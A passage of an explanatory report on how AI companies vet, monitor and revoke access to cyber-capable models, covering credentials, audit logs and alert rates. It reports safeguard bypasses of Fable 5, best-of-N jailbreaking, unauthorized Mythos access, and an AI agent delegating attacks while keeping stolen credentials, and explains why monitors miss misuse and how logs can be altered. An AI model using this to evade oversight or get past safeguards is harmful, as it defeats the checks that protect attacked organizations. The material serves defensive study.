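The gateway can enforce only conditions it can check. It can read a clock or an access setting, but it can't easily tell whether an exploit is meant for the bank's own server or someone else's. Macaroons therefore work best when a task needs much less access than the person starting it has. An agent that has to write exploits would still need close supervision and a restricted network. A thief could also use a copied macaroon until it expired, although it would be less useful than the tester's own key.

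### Internal work and work for customers

Anthropic's ordinary approval allows internal work, which covers an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug hunting that follows the rules of the relevant bounty programme. If the bank also wanted to test the systems of small credit unions that use its payment service, it would be working for customers and would need separate approval for each service or product it offered them.

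Anthropic divides such offerings according to how close the customer gets to the model:

| Offering | What the customer can do | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
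| Unconstrained product | Use any other kind of product, such as one that accepts prompts | Not yet available |

The bank's work for the credit unions could be a managed service. Its testers would operate Claude and send each credit union a report. But if the bank gave the credit unions a chat window connected to its Red Team workspace, it would be offering an unconstrained product, which Anthropic doesn't yet allow.

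OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling Daybreak, embedding it in a product or passing outsiders' requests through it. Companies that want to serve others have to join a separate partner programme. Its members include consultancies such as Accenture and security firms such as CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* describes two routes: managed services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model, and product integrations, in which customers receive selected output from a limited tool. In both, access to the model stays with the partner.

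The two companies' categories are similar, but Anthropic's conditions are more specific. Anthropic limits constrained products to its defensive tier. OpenAI says partners can use Blue or Red depending on the work, and that safeguards "can include" identity checks, a defined scope for testing, and monitoring. An outsider can't tell from this which safeguards a particular product has.

Both issuers keep customers from writing prompts because a customer who can write them benefits from vetting that only the seller went through. Suppose a testing firm has 75 approved users and sells a chat tool to 2,000 customers, of whom 1%, or 20, are malicious. If customers can write prompts, all 20 can ask for exploits. They never showed the issuer an ID or described their work, but their requests arrive under the firm's credential, which makes the firm a confused deputy for its customers. The limit of 75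 users then does little to restrict who can use the function. The firm could vet its customers itself, but the issuer would then depend on checks it did not design.

Hiding the prompt doesn't remove all the danger. A customer of a constrained product may still choose which files it examines, and those files can contain hidden instructions. The customer could also submit someone else's code, as with Claude Security. A managed service is safer because staff can notice either problem, provided they have time to read what they send out.

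### When the administrator is the weak point

Much of this depends on administrators, which seems risky. They may approve a colleague because a manager is in a hurry, or use the functions themselves for something the bank never authorized. Ordinary vetting would miss both problems, since the bank is honest and its application was accurate. The TD Bank case showed that an institution's good standing doesn't guarantee that its staff will behave well.

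The issuers' rules only partly limit careless approvals. The cap of 75 limits how many people can get Red Team Access by mistake. Anthropic also requires everyone with this access to belong to the named team, but it doesn't ask applicants for a list of members. Unless it asks for names later, it can't easily tell whether an administrator has approved someone outside the team.

Under both companies' instructions, one administrator can change the settings alone, so the bank would have to require a second approval through its own procedures. Suppose, with invented figures, that an administrator approves one in 20 unsuitable requests. If a second person checks independently and makes mistakes at the same rate, only one in 400 gets through. The benefit disappears if the second person approves whatever the first has signed. The second approver should therefore be someone who knows the testing team,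 such as its lead, and should see the reason for the request. The bank could also review the member list regularly to find people who have moved to other jobs.

Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent on the Console because an administrator already belongs to the security workspace and needs nobody's approval. The bank's best defence is to have few administrators. If each administrator had a 1% chance of misusing the access in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 5.9% with six administrators and 3.0% with three. The bank also needs a record of administrators' actions that they cannot alter.

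Claude Enterprise lets the bank keep the two jobs further apart, because an Owner has to change roles before using the restricted functions. But someone who can manage the "Identity & Access" settings can still edit their own role to give it more power. Anthropic advises customers to reserve that permission for trusted security and IT administrators. The bank could also give its auditors view-only access to these settings so they could spot an administrator who had joined the testers' group, although that person might already have used the access by then.

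## Preventing theft of credentials and revoking them

An administrator who chooses every user carefully can still lose control of access if someone steals a tester's login or copies a key. Issuers and customers can make stolen credentials harder to use and revoke them once they notice the theft. Unless otherwise dated, the rules in this section are those of early December 2026.

### Why a copied key works

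An API key is a bearer credential. The service grants the permissions of the key's project to whoever presents the key, whether that is the bank's program or a stranger who found it in a log file or in code that a developer published by accident. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the bank's program keeps working and nobody notices anything missing.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes services that resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, based on an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. The services keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and partly by giving buyers a different model from the one they paid for. They sell ordinary access, and a key that also loosened a model's cyber safeguards would probably sell for more.

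### Tying a login to a device

A hardware security key is a small device that its owner plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. When the owner registers it with a website, the device creates a pair of linked numbers. The website stores the public number, and the private one never leaves the device. Each login then works as follows:

1. The website sends a random challenge that it has not used before.
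2. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The owner touches the device, which uses the private number to sign the challenge and the address.
4. The website checks the signature against the public number.

A criminal who records one login cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. A fake login page doesn't help the criminal either, because the signature would contain the fake page's address. Passwords and six-digit codes lack this protection, since a victim can type them into a fake page and the criminal can enter them on the real one within seconds.

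Individuals with Daybreak Blue must use a hardware key, and their login credential, or passkey, has to stay on that device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager, which software can often copy to other devices, doesn't count towards OpenAI's requirement. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model so that OpenAI can check that the model is suitable.

OpenAI has published several dates for this requirement. It first told individual members using its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting that also accepted software passkeys, from 1 June. On 10 August, OpenAI said that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September, but its later help page gives existing users until 1 October. The September date may have applied only to new applicants. But Biometric Update had reported in July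 that current members would have to comply by 1 September to keep their access, so OpenAI seems to have given them an extra month without explaining why.

Organizations can instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing. Anthropic asks for phishing-resistant logins in its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December.

Tying access to a device can lock people out if they lose it. Someone who has lost every registered sign-in method can use a saved recovery key, but OpenAI makes them wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account permanently. Hardware keys protect only the login. Once a tester has logged in, malicious software on their laptop can copy the token that keeps the browser signed in. Hardware keys also don't protect API keys, because programs send API keys without anyone touching a device.

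### Protecting the access of programs

One way to protect a program's access is to replace its API key with a token that expires after a few minutes or hours. The program then needs a way to get the next token. If it used a stored password, a thief could steal the password instead.

Workload identity federation avoids the stored password by relying on the company that runs the computer. "Workload" is the industry's word for a running program. Details vary between providers, but the usual steps are:

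1. The bank tells the AI company to accept statements from the bank's cloud provider about one particular program.
2. The cloud provider gives that program a signed statement of its identity, valid for a short time.
3. The program sends the statement to the AI company, which checks the signature and the program's name.
4. The AI company returns a token that works for, say, 15 minutes. The program repeats the process when it needs another.

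Developers no longer have a lasting secret to paste into the wrong place. Anyone who obtains the token can still use it until it expires. A stricter design can prevent this by binding the token to a private key held by the program, so that each request needs a fresh signature.

Anthropic is moving its customers away from API keys. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days until 15 December and none after that, and Anthropic recommends that customers switch to workload identity federation now. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off in the Console. Confusingly, Anthropic also asks applicants for those tiers to attest that they replace their API keys at least every seven days, though this may refer to keys elsewhere in the organization. In practice, customers must still turn keys off, because a workspace that allows them stays inactive.

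The fictional bank therefore could not use API keys for its Red Team workspace. OpenAI still accepts API keys for Daybreak, and its instructions give no maximum lifetime for them.

With an address allowlist, the service accepts a key only if the request comes from an internet address that the customer has registered. OpenAI requires this for GPT-6 Cyber. A copied key won't work from a thief's home, and faking a registered address wouldn't help, because the reply would go to that address instead of to the thief. The check is much weaker against an intruder inside the bank's network. It is also weak against other employees if the bank sends all its traffic through a single address, since the branch manager's computer would pass as easily as a tester's.

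### Four ways for access to end

Access can end by expiry, suspension, narrowing or revocation. A key expires at a time fixed in advance, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Suspension stops access but keeps the approval, so access can resume once the holder has fixed the problem. Narrowing removes part of the access, as when an issuer moves a customer from Daybreak Red to Blue. Revocation ends the approval, and the holder has to apply again.

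OpenAI's rules for individuals show how easily suspending access can be confused with revoking approval. Its help page says in one place that a person whose login security falls short can stay verified while access is suspended, and in another that such a person can lose their approval and must repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of success. In both cases the ordinary safeguards apply, and OpenAI's notice may be the user's only way to tell which has happened.

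The issuer or administrator also has to decide how much access to withdraw. If a thief has copied one key, deleting that key and issuing another should be enough. If a tester has misused the access, the bank can remove the tester from the project. The issuer needs to revoke the bank's whole approval only if it no longer trusts the bank. Anthropic's seat limit is much less precise, since exceeding it by one administrator suspends every workspace with special access.

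### How a withdrawal takes effect

A service that accepts credentials needs a way to learn that the issuer has revoked one. Website certificates have had this problem for decades, and engineers have tried three main solutions.

| Method | How it normally works | What happens if the supporting service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The issuer publishes a list of cancelled credentials, and servers download copies at intervals | Servers use the old copy, so earlier cancellations hold but new ones have no effect |
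| Online status check | The server asks about a credential when someone presents it | The server must either accept credentials it cannot check or refuse them |
| Short lifetime | The issuer refuses to renew the credential | Existing tokens work until they expire, and then everyone loses access |

When a server's online check fails or its revocation list becomes too old, it must either accept credentials unchecked or refuse them. Accepting them, known as failing open, keeps honest users working but lets a thief who can disrupt the check go on using a cancelled credential. Refusing them, or failing closed, keeps the thief out but also stops all 70 of the bank's testers, possibly while they are dealing with an attack. Web browsers have mostly failed open, because otherwise a fault at one certificate company could make thousands of websites unreachable.

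A better option for AI companies is to have the service answer with the ordinary safeguards in place if the check fails. The testers would lose the ability to request exploits for an hour but could still use the model to read code, and the thief would get only what any customer gets. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standards for hardware keys, OpenAI already returns individuals who don't meet its login requirements to default model access.

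Online checks are also easier for AI companies than for websites, because the company that issues the credential usually runs the servers that accept it. But changes do not take effect immediately. OpenAI allows about 15 minutes for a change to a project's settings and 10 minutes for a change to a role, and these delays presumably apply to turning access off as well as on. When a cloud provider serves the model, the change may also have to reach that provider's systems.

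### How long a thief can use a stolen key

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a credential. It ends when the credential expires or when someone cuts it off, whichever comes first:

exposure window = min(*R*, *D* + *J* + *P*)

*R* is the credential's remaining life when it is stolen. *D* is the time until someone detects the theft, *J* is the time they take to decide what to do, and *P* is the time the revocation takes to reach every server.

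Suppose the bank takes 24 hours to notice a theft and four hours to decide to act, and the change takes 15 minutes to spread. The total is 28.25 hours. The table compares this with slower detection and with shorter remaining credential lifetimes.

| Stolen credential | Remaining life | Detection, decision and propagation | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seven-day key | 168 hours | 28.25 hours | 28.25 hours |
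| New seven-day key, theft noticed after ten days | 168 hours | 244.25 hours | 168 hours |
| Seven-day key with 12 hours left | 12 hours | 28.25 hours | 12 hours |
| New 15-minute token | 0.25 hours | 28.25 hours | 0.25 hours |

Faster detection would greatly shorten the window for a new seven-day key, to 5.25 hours if the bank noticed the theft within an hour. It wouldn't help with the token in this example, because propagation alone takes as long as the token lasts. The seven-day limit mainly helps with thefts that nobody notices, because a stolen key stops working within a week, whereas one without an expiry date could work for years.

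These figures assume the thief has only the one credential. A thief who controls the machine on which the bank's program runs can request a new token whenever the old one expires, just as the program does. Someone who has stolen an administrator's login may be able to create new keys. *R* then has no fixed limit, and the exposure window becomes *D* + *J* + *P* again. In 28.25 hours, the thief could use 113 consecutive 15-minute tokens. The bank would have to revoke the machine's right to renew, and the last token could still work for up to 15 minutes after that unless the service could cancel it separately.

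Short lifetimes therefore work well against someone who finds a token in a log, but badly against someone who has taken over the computer. The formula also measures time rather than harm, and a thief may need only one successful request to get a working exploit. The thief still has that exploit after the credential is revoked, so the bank has to work out from its records what was obtained, then repair the flaw or warn whoever runs the software.

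### The reported access to Mythos Preview

The best-known case of outsiders reaching a restricted model involved someone who already had legitimate access. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

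Bloomberg relied on documentation and a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). This statement neither confirmed nor denied the account. At that stage, Anthropic had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. The group reportedly built simple websites with the model and carried out no attacks, but the only evidence for this comes from the same source.

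According to Fortune, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so the exposure lasted at least two weeks. Anthropic's statement does not make clear whether the company had noticed the access before a journalist asked. As of late April, Anthropic had not said whether it had revoked the access, according to the trade publication VKTR.

A hardware key would probably not have prevented this, because it protects a login from theft but does little when the owner is willing to share it. A seven-day limit would not have helped either if the contractor could keep getting new credentials. An allowlist might have stopped users outside the contractor's network, unless they were connecting through it. The case also shows a gap in vetting, because Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing partners individually but the group came in through a supplier.

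### What the terms allow

OpenAI's agreement with Daybreak organizations prohibits this kind of sharing for the organization's ID, its API keys and the IDs of approved users. A customer that suspects unauthorized use must tell OpenAI immediately. This duty could considerably shorten the time it takes to detect a theft if customers don't fear losing access for reporting it, but the agreement doesn't protect them from losing access for that reason.

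Both companies keep wide powers to withdraw access. Anthropic may act "in our sole discretion if we see activity that violates our policies". OpenAI doesn't need to show that the customer broke a rule, and may take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or add new conditions.

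The companies' general terms add further grounds for suspension. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such terms, quotes OpenAI as saying it may suspend users to comply with the law or prevent harm, and will try to give advance notice. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms also cover security risks, legal restrictions and changes by its own suppliers, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses during an interruption.

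Individuals on Daybreak Blue can also lose their approval through routine account changes, such as turning off Advanced Account Security, removing their last hardware key or switching to a plan that doesn't qualify. OpenAI tells them which requirement they no longer meet. They have to reapply after correcting the problem, and support staff can't reverse a refusal, as the verification fault in August showed.

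Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days, but doesn't say whether customers whose access it has withdrawn can do the same. Neither company's programme rules describe an appeal to anyone outside the company. A customer could sue for breach of contract, but a clause that gives the company sole discretion would make that difficult, and a court would take months.

Anthropic hears appeals against bans on ordinary accounts. Between July and December 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals. Because Anthropic judged appeals against its own decisions, the other 97% may not all have been correct. The figures also don't give an overall error rate, because most banned users did not appeal. Comparable figures for the vetted programmes would be far more useful, but neither company appears to publish them.

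Cases of vetted customers losing access for proven misuse are also hard to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts since early July to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which can help train a rival model. OpenAI says it disrupted the campaign, but because the aim was to copy a model's abilities, the case reveals little about how OpenAI would treat a security firm that attacked a system without permission.

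In the clearest reported removal of a vetted organization, the reason was alleged ties to China rather than alleged misuse. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, was one of the roughly 150 organizations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. Shortly afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke its access to Mythos because of the alleged ties, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to WIRED's reporting as relayed by Tom's Hardware. SK Telecom denied having such ties. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes that SK Telecom's parent group has major business interests in China and held a stake in a state-owned Chinese carrier until 2009. These facts may explain the officials' concern, but they are not evidence that SK Telecom misused or shared the model.

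### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Days later, the US government forced a much larger withdrawal. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

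The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. An issuer can restrict access only by attributes it has information about. Anthropic knew which organizations had Mythos 5, but not the citizenship of each employee who used it, and it knew even less about the general public. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls that check users' nationality.

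The letter gave no details of the security concern. The best-supported explanation is a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later said this report had led to the order.

Concern about China may also have contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Fortune. The dispute over SK Telecom makes it plausible that officials were worried about China in general, but it doesn't confirm that any Chinese group gained access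 to Mythos.

Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for others with access to the Amazon report to check. If the claim is right, suspending Fable 5 denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The claim would not address the suspicion about China, which concerned who had used Mythos rather than what the bypass could do.

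The suspension lasted about 18 days. On 26 June, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then, it had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

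The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to it, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

### Fair process when speed matters

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the directive and how the government had decided on it. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A security firm removed from the Cyber Verification Program could ask Anthropic for a similar process, because the program's published rules don't guarantee the firm reasons, a deadline or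 an independent review.

The difficulty is that a fair hearing takes time, and a thief can do a great deal of harm in that time. An issuer can deal with this by separating the decision to suspend from the decision to revoke. Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects real theft or misuse, *H* the harm that immediate suspension would prevent in that case, and *C* the cost to an honest holder of losing access during the investigation. Immediate suspension is worthwhile when:

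*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If misuse of a credential would do 19 times as much harm as wrongly suspending it, the issuer should suspend it whenever the probability of misuse exceeds 5%. At that threshold, up to 19 out of 20 suspensions could affect honest holders, which is tolerable only if each suspension is short and narrow. Suspending one of a bank's keys disrupts the bank much less than suspending the whole organization, so the issuer can do it on weaker evidence.

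Revocation needs stronger evidence than suspension. Once a suspension has stopped the immediate harm, another day of investigation adds little risk, while a mistaken revocation could drive away a testing firm's clients. US courts use similar reasoning when a government agency cuts off a benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra procedures, and the government's interest. It allowed an agency to stop disability payments before a full hearing because a hearing would follow. The ruling does not bind private companies, but the same order, an interim stop followed by a full hearing, would suit them.

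An issuer could, for example, suspend the affected key at once and tell the administrator within an hour which key was suspended and what kind of activity caused the alert. If nobody confirmed the suspicion within two days, access would return automatically. Before revoking an organization's approval, the issuer would hear its side, and someone who did not make the first decision would review the case. The organization could then appeal to a reviewer outside the issuing company.

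The two-day deadline is the hardest part to defend, because investigating a skilled attacker can easily take longer, and access would then be restored automatically before the investigation ended. The issuer could ask the outside reviewer for an extension, which would at least require it to show some evidence. The same arrangement would have been useful in June, when the government may have had intelligence about Mythos that it could not share with Anthropic. A reviewer with a security clearance could have examined that intelligence.

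Giving reasons can help a criminal, as it can with rejected applications. An issuer can reduce this problem by describing the activity but not the detection method. For example, "Requests from an unfamiliar country on Tuesday night" would let an honest bank check whether one of its testers was travelling. But a thief who read the same notice would learn to use an IP address in the bank's own country, so the issuer might do better to send it to an administrator through a separate channel than to the suspected account.

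## Audit trails and the detection of misuse

An alert about stolen access starts an investigation, and the investigators depend on whatever records someone kept beforehand. Suppose a payments company tells the fictional bank that an attacker broke into one of its servers. The exploit was for software the bank also uses, and the attack came from one of the bank's internet addresses. An investigator would want to know:

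1. Which person or program asked a model for the exploit?
2. Did that person have access at the time, and who had given it to them?
3. What did they ask for, and what did the model produce?
4. Did the model only write the code, or did it also run it?
5. Had the server's owner agreed to a test?

### A complete record

The table shows an invented record of one request, in which a tester at the bank uses GPT-5.6-Cyber to check a flaw in payment software. For each field, the last column lists what an investigator could not establish without it.

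| Field | Entry | What the investigator could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 | Whether someone has deleted a neighbouring record |
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Whether the tester had access at that moment |
| Holder | Tester 41, logged in with a hardware key | Which of the 70 testers was responsible |
| Agent | None | Whether a person or an AI agent made the request |
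| Organization and project | The bank's API organization, `payments-test` | Which approval and which list of members applied |
| Tier | Daybreak Red, selected in the request | Whether the model was running with reduced refusals |
| Model | `gpt-5.6-cyber` | Which model wrote the code |
| OpenAI's request ID | `req_7c1e…` | Which entry in OpenAI's logs to compare |
| Request | Digest `9f3a…`, full text in a locked archive | What the tester asked for |
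| Output | Digest `41bd…`, full text in the same archive | Whether the attacker's exploit came from this request |
| Tool actions | Three commands, run from a bank test machine against 10.20.4.17 | Whether the model carried out an attack or only described one |
| Authorization claimed | Test order 118, for 10.20.4.0 to 10.20.4.255, 1 to 11 December | Whether the tester claimed permission for this target |
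| Grant | Change record 47,902 | Who let tester 41 into the project |

The digests are short codes that a standard calculation, called a hash function, produces from a text. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. The bank can therefore keep the digest in a log that many people read and the full text in an archive that few can open. If the archive is lost, the digest can still confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can turn it back into the text. However, someone could work out a very short or predictable request by guessing the wording and checking each guess against the digest. Adding a secret random number to the text before calculating the digest prevents this.

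The grant field points to a separate entry, which the bank made when an administrator added tester 41 to the project. That entry records the administrator, the team lead who approved the change, the reason, and the members before and after. A list of current members would not be enough, because an administrator could join the project at noon, get an exploit and leave at one o'clock, and the list would look the same that afternoon as it had in the morning.

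The authorization field records only what the tester claims. A dishonest tester could enter the number of a genuine test order for a different job, so the investigator has to read the order and compare it with the target. Here the order covers both the target's address and the date of the test. If the commands had gone to the payments company's server instead, the investigator would have seen that the order didn't cover it.

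### Making changes to the log visible

A dishonest administrator might edit the log to hide what happened. To expose such edits, the bank can link its records in a hash chain. Each record gets a code that depends on the record itself and on the code before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

*H* is the hash function, and the chain starts from a fixed value, *h*(0). If someone changes the target address in record 48,213, the record's stored code no longer matches its contents. An administrator who corrects that code causes a mismatch at record 48,214, and so on to the end of the log.

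However, someone who controls the whole log can change a record, recalculate every code from that point on and store the new ones, which leaves a consistent chain. For a million short records, this takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. They can also delete the most recent records, and the shorter chain will still be valid.

The bank can make altered or deleted records detectable by sending its latest code to an outside auditor every hour. The code reveals nothing about the records' contents. If the auditor receives the code for record 48,260 at 15:00, nobody at the bank can later alter or delete that record or any earlier one without creating a mismatch with the auditor's copy. An administrator could still change the 14:32 record before 15:00, but the bank can shorten that gap by reporting more often.

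A witness can't tell whether a record was true when the bank wrote it, or whether the bank failed to write one. If an administrator turns logging off for ten minutes, the chain continues unbroken afterwards. The bank can catch this by comparing its log with records that the administrator doesn't control. If OpenAI counted 412 requests from the project that day and the bank's log contains 405, someone has to explain the difference.

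A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, lets the bank prove to an outsider that one record is in the log without revealing the others. The bank hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code, the root, remains. The witness keeps the root. In a log of four records, the bank can prove that record 3 belongs by supplying the record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The outsider repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the root.

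In a Merkle tree, each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that a record is in it. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. With a simple hash chain, someone who held only the latest hash might have to process up to a million later records to check an early one. Merkle trees also allow a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order.

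A log's operator could still show one Merkle root to the auditor and a different one to a regulator. Witnesses therefore need to compare the roots they receive, as monitors do for the public logs of website certificates, which also use Merkle trees.

Anthropic logs its staff's access to customers' data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the log is "tamper-proof" and reviewers cannot suppress or modify an entry, which protects customers from a dishonest reviewer. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone outside the company holds part of the log, so customers still have to trust Anthropic.

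### Why misuse by an approved tester looks normal

A request for a working exploit stands out on an ordinary account but is routine among Daybreak Red holders, because the tier is for writing exploits.

Suppose tester 41 gets an exploit for the bank's payment software from the model on Monday, under a valid test order, and on Thursday uses it against another company that runs the same software. The only request to the model was legitimate, so OpenAI has nothing suspicious to find. Even if the tester asked the model for help with the second attack, they could leave out the target's name.

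Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary when examined one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), so Anthropic and OpenAI look for patterns across many requests. One such pattern is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

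These patterns are weaker evidence of misuse when the user is an approved tester. A tester whose exploit keeps failing may also send hundreds of variations, and a consultancy with many clients may legitimately attack 50 organizations in a year.

### How many alerts are right

The invented vetting example left 10 malicious and 9,405 legitimate holders. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the malicious ones and 1% of the others:

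correct alerts = 10 × 0.80 = 8

false alerts = 9,405 × 0.01 ≈ 94

The monitor raises about 102 alerts, of which 8, or just under 8%, are for malicious holders. It misses two other malicious holders. As with rejected applications, honest people outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate makes most of the alerts false.

| Monitor | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
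|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of malicious and 1% of legitimate holders | 8 | 94 | 8% |
| Flags every malicious holder and 1% of legitimate ones | 10 | 94 | 10% |
| Flags 80% and 0.1% | 8 | 9 | 46% |
| Flags 80% and 5% | 8 | 470 | 2% |

Reducing false alerts improves the result far more than catching the last two offenders. False alerts also accumulate over time. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of legitimate holders each month, and each month is independent, about 11% of them, or more than 1,000 people, will come under suspicion at least once over a year.

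An 8% chance of misuse may justify briefly suspending one key, but not revoking a firm's approval. About 12 of every 13 people flagged would be honest. An investigator needs further evidence, preferably of a kind the monitor did not already use.

The test order is probably the best such evidence, because it shows whether the owner of the target had agreed. The bank's network records are also useful. If tester 41 obtained an exploit for the payment server but no test traffic ever reached it, somebody should ask what the exploit was for. A login from a new device suggests theft, though a careful thief can connect through the tester's own laptop. Calling the tester on a known number can confirm whether they made the request, but not whether they had a good reason.

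After the alert, the odds that the holder is malicious are 8 to 94. Suppose the investigator then finds a target outside the test order, and that this is 20 times as common among malicious holders as among legitimate ones who trigger the same alert. The finding multiplies the odds by 20, giving 160 to 94, or a probability of about 63%. That justifies serious questions, but the holder may only have mistyped an address.

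Investigating 102 alerts at four hours each would take one analyst about ten working weeks. An issuer without enough staff for this will be tempted to suspend developers without investigating, or to close alerts without reading them.

### What the companies have published

This calculation requires two figures that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published for approved security users: the share of malicious users that monitoring catches and the share of legitimate users that it wrongly flags. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried Anthropic's newest monitoring system before its public release. No detection rates from those trials seem to be public.

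The available figures do not measure how well misuse by approved testers is detected. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies to a single known way around the safeguards, which an approved tester has no need to use.

Wybitul's figure of roughly 0.5% for wrongly refused queries is closer to a false alarm rate, but it applies to single queries. A tester who sent 100 harmless queries a day would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm each day if the errors were independent. The rate for security work could well be higher because much of it resembles an attack.

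Known cases don't show how much misuse goes undetected either. Anthropic caught the operation against 50 organizations, but nobody can say how many similar operations it missed. The company may have learned of the reported access to Mythos Preview only from a journalist.

An outside evaluator could measure the detection rate by staging misuse. With the bank's agreement, its testers could mix 100 harmless tasks that look like real violations into their normal work, while the evaluator counted the alerts. If 80 of the tasks raised an alert, the true rate for tasks of that kind would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The evaluator would need to keep the plan secret from the people who run the monitor, who might otherwise watch the bank more closely than usual.

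### Anthropic's retention rules

A monitoring system needs stored requests to find patterns across them. But prompts from a bank's security team can reveal flaws the bank has not yet repaired, and the bank may have legal duties that restrict who can read the prompts. Many regulated companies therefore insisted on zero data retention, under which the AI provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

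Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Mythos and Fable models from version 5 to 5.2, whose prompts and outputs must be kept for at least 30 days. The data is then deleted automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal reason to keep it. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had predicted the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business if competitors did not follow.

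The Cyber Verification Program extends mandatory retention to the Opus and Sonnet models that approved customers use. An organization that already has an exemption for Mythos or Fable can use every model in the program with zero retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic offers some customers a temporary exemption for the Fable models and can change or withdraw that exemption.

Even under the exemption, Anthropic's safeguards check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An investigator might therefore learn that a classifier flagged something at 14:32 without being able to see what the tester had written.

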